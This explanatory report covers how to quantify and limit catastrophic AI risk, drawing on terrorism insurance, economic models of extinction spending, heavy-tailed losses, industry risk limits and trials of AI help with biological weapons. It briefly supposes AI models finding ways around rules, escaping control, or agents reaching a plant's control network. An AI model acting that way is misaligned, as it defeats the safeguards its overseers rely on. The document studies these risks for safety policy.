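American insurers already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government organize the same exercise for AI.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The act created a program in which the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. Nearly all sizable insurers have had to answer since 2017, when more than 700 companies took part. The whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

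In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive the exact coordinates and estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims. In an earlier modeled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

Carpenter and his co-authors argue that much of this would apply to AI. An insurer that can estimate the losses from a cyberattack or a biological weapon can do so whether or not AI helped cause it. A detailed scenario also draws attention to countermeasures, even if the loss estimates are rough. They accept that an AI disaster could be global and that one event could set off others, which would make the exercise much harder.

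They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible stories. The terrorism data call doesn't seem able to do that by itself because, as they describe it, insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, not the chance that it will. Their answers would fill in the harm column of the table above but not the probabilities.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, had proposed a fuller version in which insurers would estimate probabilities too. It starts from a standard insurance model:

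X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of events by then, and each Z is the loss from one event. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event.

Nobody has a full list of the AI events to count, whereas doctors studying a drug that may damage the liver know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* therefore divides events into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. One team would keep writing scenarios, which moves events out of the last group, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. Separating the teams should help keep the people who wrote a frightening story from also deciding how likely it is.

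Insurers and start-ups have begun to work on AI losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to help insurers price AI risk and offer special coverage, according to a LawAI blog post by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Moody's, a risk analytics company, is developing a tool that assigns losses to the categories in the terrorism data call.

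AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* argues that the market cannot currently insure extreme AI losses and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if the disaster happens. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI from their policies and lacking data on the frequency and size of losses. It recommends a government backstop for correlated losses, which strike many customers at once. Unlike a hurricane, which damages one coast, a flaw in a popular AI model could affect customers everywhere on the same day.

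Trout (2024) points out that governments have often acted as insurers of last resort, including for terrorism and nuclear power. A government can pay for a loss without knowing its probability, but the public then bears the risk. No insurer, public or private, could compensate anyone after human extinction.

### Jones's calculation for extinction

Economists can still ask how much people should pay to make extinction less likely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000).

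That figure is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend depends on what the money can achieve, which Jones represents with a formula equivalent to

risk after spending = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, ξ is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP), and n is the total spent, in years of GDP. Jones's main case uses a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, sets both φ and ξ at one half, and gives no weight to future generations.

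His model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the main case | Recommended spending per year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
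| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones advises spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

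These recommendations appear too high given Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in blocks of ten years' income, so a life worth 180 years of consumption should be valued at 18 blocks, but the model uses 180. With 18, recommended spending in the main case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Counting one future generation triples the value of avoiding extinction in Jones's model and raises recommended spending to just under 3% of GDP a year. The answer then depends on how much weight future people get, which Jones had hoped to avoid.

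Other work makes the general case for more spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even at a risk of about 1%, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year if that would guarantee safety, which is a generous assumption. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without assuming longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Voters who reject longtermism may still accept cost-benefit analysis, which governments use for road safety, so this argument could make agreement easier.

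In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, as Jones assumes in the main case. Lashkari also asks about disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power, and notes that it is unclear what the safety spending would buy.

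### When the average does not settle

In many fields, expected harm soon barely changes as an analyst adds rarer and larger events to the calculation. But when losses are heavy-tailed, the probability of an event falls so slowly as its size grows that the rarest events can dominate expected harm.

Every column in the invented example below assumes a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The columns differ only in how much the chance falls with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Each row shows expected deaths per year when the assessor caps the death toll at a given number and counts any larger event as if it killed only that many people.

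| Cap on deaths | Chance falls 100-fold | Chance falls 10-fold | Chance falls about 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 79 | 623 |
| 100 million | 20 | 125 | 6,315 |
| 8 billion | 20 | 169 | 56,559 |

The assessor could safely ignore events above a million deaths in the first column, but nearly all the expected harm in the last column comes from events larger than any on record. Data on smaller accidents might not show which column is right, because all three columns start from the same 1% chance.

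The expected *value* of a loss can be infinite, even though expected deaths can't be while the population is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change with his "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argues that people can't learn the probabilities of extreme disasters accurately from experience. Accounting for that uncertainty gives the forecast a heavy tail, even after the analyst has updated it on all the data.

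In standard economic formulas, a dollar is worth more to someone who has less, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of near-zero consumption doesn't fall fast enough to offset this rise, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite. The formulas then seem to imply that society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by limiting it with a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization or the natural world as a whole. The result depends critically on that figure, which he could describe only as "presumably very big".

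The dispute over extinction also affects this calculation. If only living people count, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction would add 8 expected deaths a year to the 1,056 from the three outcomes at the start of this section. If the 10¹⁶ future people in Cremer and Kemp's low estimate also count, it would add 10 million expected lives lost a year, more than 9,000 times the total for the other three outcomes. Two assessors who agreed on every probability but not on whether to count future people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about where to spend money.

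### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem was a useful warning but doubted that it applied to climate change. In his 2010 discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he points out that a formula like Weitzman's would have society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. Societies accept very small risks of total ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. He therefore suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

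He also looked for evidence that the tail was thinner than Weitzman feared. Ice cores suggested that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, large falls in output were common, but the largest were too rare to produce an infinite result unless people were much more averse to risk than economists usually find.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared far more about the basic ideas behind his approach than about the technical details.

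Nordhaus's evidence is much less useful for AI. Ice cores can't set an upper limit on the harm an AI system could do, and records of past economic disasters come only from countries where people survived to keep them. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among the events that deserve attention.

His other contribution is easier to transfer. He suggests testing how much a decision depends on the tail by adding rarer events and seeing whether the best policy changes. In his example, a city must decide how far from a fault buildings must be. If the best distance is 100 meters after considering earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, and still about 100 meters after considering those that happen once in 10,000, the city can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters, the decision depends mostly on the tail.

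The test applies to the policy rather than to the total harm. If no measure could prevent the worst outcome, that outcome might greatly increase the expected harm without affecting the choice between measures.

### Deciding without knowing the tail

Assessors can keep rare, extreme losses from dominating the expected harm by capping losses and publishing the cap, ideally with results for several caps, as in the table above. The world's population is a natural cap for deaths among living people. A lower cap is harder to defend because it assumes that deaths beyond it don't count.

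Assessors can also report the tail separately. In the three-outcome example, they could write "56 expected deaths a year from events that kill fewer than a million people, and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million." Readers who distrust the pandemic estimate can still use the first figure, and those who care most about the pandemic can see the risk that an average would hide.

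Using a robust decision rule means choosing an option that performs reasonably well across a range of probabilities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. Safety inspections would halve the chances of both the chemical release and the power failure, preventing 28 expected deaths a year. Screening synthetic DNA orders would reduce the chance of the pandemic by a tenth.

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths prevented by inspections | Expected deaths prevented by DNA screening |
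|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 28 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28 | 1,000 |

Lashkari suggests a "max-min" rule, in which the decision-maker assumes the worst probability in the plausible range and picks the action that does best under it. In this case, that action is DNA screening. The rule gives a lot of power to whoever sets the pessimistic end of the range, since someone can always propose a higher probability.

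A break-even calculation is often more useful. Screening prevents more deaths than inspections if the yearly chance of the pandemic is above about 1 in 360,000. People who disagree about the exact chance might still agree on whether it is above that threshold, and the government could then choose between screening and inspections.

### How AI compares with fields that have loss records

Expected-harm calculations are easiest to carry out, and to repeat, where many losses have already happened.

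| Field | What the records contain | What assessors have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Storms and earthquakes | Many events and the resulting claims | The size and frequency of the very largest events |
| Pathogen research | Infections of laboratory workers | Whether an infection would spread, and how many people would die |
| Terrorism data call | The location and value of insured property | The attack; insurers don't estimate its probability |
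| Severe harm from AI | Ordinary accidents and crimes, with little on AI's role | Which events are possible, how often they would happen and how large they would be |

Even in pathogen research, where assessors had counted how often the first step occurred, estimates for different laboratories differed by a factor of more than a million. For severe AI harm, assessors usually have no reliable count for any step. A second team could repeat the multiplication exactly and still have no reason to trust the estimate for the most extreme outcomes.

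AI loss records also go out of date faster. Insurers can still use data from a 1990 storm to help estimate next year's storm losses, but claims involving a two-year-old AI model may be of little use in predicting losses from its replacement. More data will help most with frequent, moderate losses such as fraud and faulty software, which insurers can learn to price as claims come in.

For larger losses, assessors can count near misses, which happen more often than disasters. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that dangerous exposures in laboratories outnumber confirmed infections. At the chemical plant, a near miss would be any time an agent reached the control network but an operator or the automatic shutoff stopped it. Ten such cases in a year would show that the first step in the pathway was common, even if nobody had been hurt.

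## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Suppose an assessor concludes that the chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a release that kills 60 people. Whether the owner should keep the plant open still depends on how large a chance people are willing to accept, and further study of valves and networks can't reveal that. Someone has to set a limit and compare the estimate with it.

Setting a limit on risk is a value judgment. Neighbors who gain nothing from a plant may want a lower limit than workers whose jobs depend on it. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways regulators choose a limit: looking at the risks people already accept, such as driving, copying the limits used in other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries.

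### Where three industries got their numbers

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a "catastrophic" failure as one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a failure, which would prevent safe flight and landing, should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Engineers can use the label without a theory of catastrophe because it comes with a definition and a permitted probability. The figure is one in 10 million for "hazardous" failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for "major" failures.

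British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight-hours.

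*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the commission's safety advisers asked for numerical goals in May 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Under the policy the commission adopted in 1986, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal would be 1 in 2 million. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer within ten miles. The commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. It does not treat the goals as the sole basis for granting a license.

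*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at once is unacceptable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

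HSE based its general 50-death limit on a decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and ministers decided that the danger was only just tolerable after improvements.

HSE describes its numbers as guidelines, and public concern can override them. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The government then introduced licenses for companies that run such activities, even though deaths had been rare, because people expect a very high standard of care from anyone looking after children.

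### Lower limits for larger death tolls

A regulator can set limits for accidents of every size by drawing a line on an F-N graph. The graph shows Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve for deaths, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A site exceeds the limit if its curve rises above the line at any point.

HSE's since-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* told inspectors of major chemical sites to extend the 50-death limit to larger accidents by lowering the permitted frequency tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. This allowed an accident that kills 500 or more people at most once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 or more at most once in 500,000 years. HSE did not force companies to reduce a risk solely because it exceeded these limits.

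On this line, the number of deaths multiplied by the permitted frequency is always 0.01 a year, so large accidents get no extra weight. A steeper line would give them extra weight. In 1980 the American nuclear advisers proposed giving some extra weight to accidents with many early deaths.

Regulators can set very different limits for accidents that kill the same number of people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, and a shared severity scale would not have removed that difference.

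### As low as reasonably practicable

If a site meets the limit but falls in HSE's middle band, its owner must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding any safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a second shutoff, one that works without the network, would cut the chance of the plant's release from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent 0.0054 expected deaths a year, or 0.108 over 20 years. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £178,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a shutoff that cost £500,000. Under ALARP, the owner would have to install it unless they could show that the cost, 2.8 times the benefit, was grossly disproportionate.

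HSE never set an exact multiple. It expected the multiple to rise as a risk approached the intolerable limit, and its guidance mentions a suggested maximum of 10. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* adds that the judgment should account for the possibility of many people dying at once. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and holding back innovation.

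The rule is useful when nobody can estimate the risk well, because HSE's guidance turns it into two questions for the owner: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The contractor at the plant could answer both without estimating a probability. For example, it could stop the agent from running overnight, and would need a good reason not to. But weighing costs against benefits never rules anything out completely, so HSE also sets an upper limit on risk.

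### The experts' 10% and the British limit

In the 2026 Delphi study, experts gave 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. To compare that figure with the British limit, an assessor has to convert it from five years to one. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant,

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.10, so p ≈ 0.021, or 2.1% a year

The British limit of one in 5,000 is 0.02% a year, so the experts' figure is roughly 100 times higher.

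This comparison is only a rough guide, because the British limit comes from a decision about real installations and applies to a single site, while the 10% is an average of expert opinions about a whole class of risks. If a country had 100 chemical sites, each at the limit, the chance of such an accident at one or more of them would be about 2% a year. The experts' figure is not unusually high compared with the risk from that group of sites.

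The difference in death tolls has the opposite effect. The Delphi study's top level begins above a million deaths, far more than 50, so the table extends HSE's line to a million.

| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency on the extended line | How many times higher 2.1% is |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | About 100 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | About 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | About 2 million |

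The last row is weak evidence too, because an expert in the study could have been thinking of a $100 billion loss that killed nobody. HSE also warns that its limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and AI is less like a chemical site than either of those.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

All five industries that Touzet and colleagues compare combine estimates of likelihood with some fixed tests or requirements that apply no matter how unlikely an event is.

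| Industry | Use of probability | Fixed element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yearly chance of core damage and of a radioactive release | The plant must withstand set accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system |
| Aviation | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff |
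| Cybersecurity | Expected yearly loss in money | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring the chance of an attack |
| Finance | The loss a bank should exceed on only 5% of days | Regulators test whether the bank could survive a set crisis, such as a severe recession |
| US Navy submarines | Risks from new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries | Engineers must produce verified evidence that the hull will stay watertight |

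Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well, since a severity score ranks flaws but doesn't forbid anything. The submarine program is at the opposite extreme, refusing to certify a vessel on the basis of probabilities because nobody can verify them.

Aviation's fixed rules also limit how far a manufacturer can rely on the one-in-a-billion figure. Under the FAA's guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. A calculation that meets the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A similar rule for the chemical plant would forbid the valves and the automatic shutoff from depending on the same network, which an inspector could check by following the cables.

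Touzet and colleagues think AI needs fixed requirements too, and that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero. That is more than the requirements in other industries guarantee. For example, a reactor can pass a test for surviving a burst pipe and still melt down for another reason.

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that even tests of this kind are hard to write for AI. Nobody can list all the credible accidents for a system that people use for almost anything, a model may find a way around a rule, and researchers can't safely stage a real loss of control. They therefore want more research into AI systems that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, fixed requirements will probably work better for the equipment around a model, such as networks, shutoffs and laboratory supplies, than for the model itself.

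### Whether AI can borrow these limits

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. Their summary, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, says to "beware the analogy" with these industries because frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and people use the systems for so many purposes that the risks are hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation regulators understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI may fail in ways nobody has seen.

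Deliberate harm is another difficulty. The 1983 version of the American nuclear goals left out sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". Much of the harm people fear from AI is deliberate, so the nuclear goals offer little guidance on limiting it.

It is also unclear what unit a risk limit for AI should use. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour, and nuclear power limits apply per year of a reactor's operation. A limit for AI could apply per model, company, year or conversation, and the choice greatly affects how much harm the limit allows. For a service with a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of severe harm per conversation would mean one severe harm a day on average.

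Some participants at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. The history supports them. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear official, suggested a numerical limit in 1967, eight years before anyone had a full method for calculating reactor risk. Concorde's regulators relied on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption about the number of possible failures. When HSE first published its thinking on tolerable nuclear risk, many experts believed such numbers were too uncertain and too hard for the public to grasp. HSE went ahead because it thought people should have an accurate account of the risks.

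These examples show that people can argue productively about a limit before they can measure the risk well, but not that a regulator can enforce one at that stage. AI developers also replace their models within months, so an assessor may have to start again before having time to improve an estimate.

Koessler and colleagues give another reason to start setting a limit now, which is that a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf, whether or not it writes that level down. They expect agreement on a limit to be difficult, so they would allow plenty of time for it.

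Whoever sets a limit also has to specify which estimate to compare with it. In the earlier extortion example, the middle result was about $225 million of damage a year and the average about $440 million. A limit of $300 million would allow the model if compared with the middle result but block it if compared with the average. US nuclear regulators use the average, while HSE asks for stricter precautions as uncertainty grows.

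### Limits proposed for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless there were adequate safeguards. Jackson and colleagues find that the resulting thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. A term like "meaningful uplift" (a meaningful increase in someone's ability to build a biological weapon) identifies a real concern, but regulators can't enforce it consistently without a number.

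California's law sets a harm threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is close to HSE's 50 deaths. HSE also sets a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, whereas California gives no numerical probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Legislators could add a frequency to the law without reopening the argument over what counts as catastrophic.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to identify, at a minimum, any "substantial" increase in risk over standard tools such as internet searches. It defines "substantial" as greater than detectable. This definition is cautious, but it makes the threshold depend on the size of the study, because a trial with 1,000 people can detect a much smaller effect than a trial with 40.

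*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) compares companies' existing thresholds and proposes, for each kind of risk, either a common numerical limit or a procedure for deriving one. For misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it bases the limits on expected harm and draws on SaferAI's method of linking benchmark scores to the harm AI adds. It treats automated AI research differently.

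A limit on expected harm is simpler than an F-N line and lets regulators compare hacking with biological weapons in the same units. But expected harm is probability multiplied by consequence, and Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that this product can be the same for a rare disaster as for many small accidents. A regulator who thinks the rare disaster is worse would need a separate limit for very large events.

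### Absolute and marginal limits

An absolute limit caps the total risk from all sources, while a marginal limit caps the risk one model adds to a baseline. The difference matters when several AI systems contribute to the same danger.

Suppose the chemical plant has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a deadly release without AI. Different contractors then bring in AI agents, and each agent adds 1 in 10,000. One regulator applies HSE's absolute limit of 1 in 5,000 to the site, while another allows each agent to add up to 1 in 10,000.

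| Agents at the plant | Yearly chance of a release | Absolute limit | Marginal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 in 10,000 | Met | Not applicable |
| One | 1.5 in 10,000 | Met | Met |
| Two | 2.5 in 10,000 | Exceeded | Met by both |
| Five | 5.5 in 10,000 | Exceeded | Met by all five |

With five agents, the risk is 11 times what it was, and every contractor has complied.

Total risk can also rise because the baseline moves. If a rule allows each new model to add up to $100 million of yearly damage compared with the models already available, a developer can release one that adds $90 million. The next developer includes that model in its baseline and adds another $90 million. After five releases, yearly damage is $450 million higher without anyone breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warns that it could go undetected,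 partly because developers use different baselines.

Some companies' policies allow their thresholds to change in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that expects to change its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models can "freely proliferate" without significant catastrophic risk. The evaluation scored that company 10% on showing that its thresholds keep risk within a tolerable level. Koessler and colleagues worry about developers who also take into account the models they expect from competitors, since each developer could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

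Marginal limits are still useful because withholding one more model may prevent nothing if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. An absolute limit could also block a harmless model because older ones had already used up the permitted risk. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a marginal limit, provided that it caps the amount of added harm and not the percentage increase. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

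A baseline fixed at a particular date doesn't move. OpenAI fixes its baseline this way by comparing with the tools of about 2021, but the harm from several developers can still add up.

A regulator could control the sum by setting an absolute limit and dividing it, as Concorde's regulators did when they allowed each type of failure a hundredth of the total. The American nuclear advisers supported a similar principle, that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of a safety goal. For AI-assisted extortion, a regulator might allow $500 million of added damage a year and give each of five developers an $80 million share. It could keep the remaining $100 million in reserve for new developers and for already downloaded models that nobody can recall.

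## One risk assessed by all three methods

AI help with biological weapons is one of the few AI risks that people have assessed with all three methods. Developers have judged whether real models crossed a capability threshold for such help, researchers have divided the pathway to harm into stages and tested some of them, and forecasters have estimated how much AI changes the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic.

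### Threshold decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company hadn't yet found to be far enough below it. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Opus 4 had not technically crossed the threshold, but Anthropic couldn't rule out that it needed the protections.

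The protections for Opus 4 included filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. The filters required a moderate amount of extra computing and would sometimes block a legitimate question. Anthropic could also remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A false alarm would therefore have had fairly minor consequences, which made it easier to act on ambiguous evidence. The decision would have been much harder if the only option had been to cancel the release.

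Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). In September 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached CB-2. In June Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5, but called the one about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

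The test for CB-2 is whether a team with millions of dollars could use AI in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised this threshold on May 26, shortly before the Mythos 5 judgment, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the added doubt came from the model rather than the new wording. The evidence also doesn't combine into a single score. In April, Anthropic assessed a model using experts' attempts to get dangerous help from it, two uplift trials and several automated tests.

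OpenAI also warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, according to the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). OpenAI's Astra decision, described earlier, was about hacking but began with the same reasoning Anthropic had used for Opus 4. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and in September it concluded that the model had them.

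None of these decisions required an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

### Stages of the pathway

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a skeptical review, describes a typical chain that starts with someone's bad or misguided intention, which leads to an idea and then to biological data. Righetti's breakdown is easier to put numbers on. It covers attacks by individuals or very small groups, not governments, and divides the pathway into six questions.

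| Question | What uplift trials have measured |
|---|---|
| How many people have a given level of training? | Nothing, but assessors can count them |
| What share of them could make a virus in a laboratory? | Some of the skills involved |
| What share would someone catch or stop? | The quality of written plans only |
| What share would try in a given year? | Nothing |
| How likely is an attack to start an epidemic? | Nothing |
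| How many people would die? | Nothing |

For the untested stages, Righetti relied on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, and expert judgment. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% without further AI help. It rises to about 1% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a known virus and can also help produce satisfactory attack plans, and if no new safeguards are added. The 90% range for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

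By a rough calculation from the report's main estimates, about half of that increase in probability comes from an assumption about motives. Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of people without a biology doctorate who try to make a virus in a given year, perhaps because making one would seem more achievable. No trial could ethically test this assumption.

### What the trials found

RAND (2024) tested planning and found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans that people wrote with AI and plans they wrote without it. That result is now mainly historical because developers have replaced the models it covers many times.

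Later researchers tested knowledge and laboratory skill and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The AI models often did better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

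*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier, which ran in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted tasks that represented part of the work of producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

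With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports partial progress, which is more worrying. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A combined analysis estimated the success rate with AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

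The participants could use Claude Opus 4 without its filters, so this trial is a partial check on Anthropic's decision. It is also close to a test of Righetti's threshold, which is a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science graduates who can make a virus. A 95% interval calculated from the counts above extends to a benefit from AI of only about 7 points, so AI models in mid-2025 probably weren't giving novices that much help within eight weeks, although the tasks and participants don't match Righetti's definition exactly.

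Anthropic's caution could still have been reasonable. It had to decide in May 2025, before the trial began, and the results came out the following February. The researchers warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which would have made the work easier than in real life, but they gave participants little time and no human help.

People still disagree about what the trial shows. Many explained the result by "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models answered more accurately. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial is a weaker guide to what AI could do in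 late 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue that security specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by repeating the trial with current models, but they would still be testing only some of the pathway. The 2025 trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and doing the work from start to finish, and researchers can't test the later stages safely.

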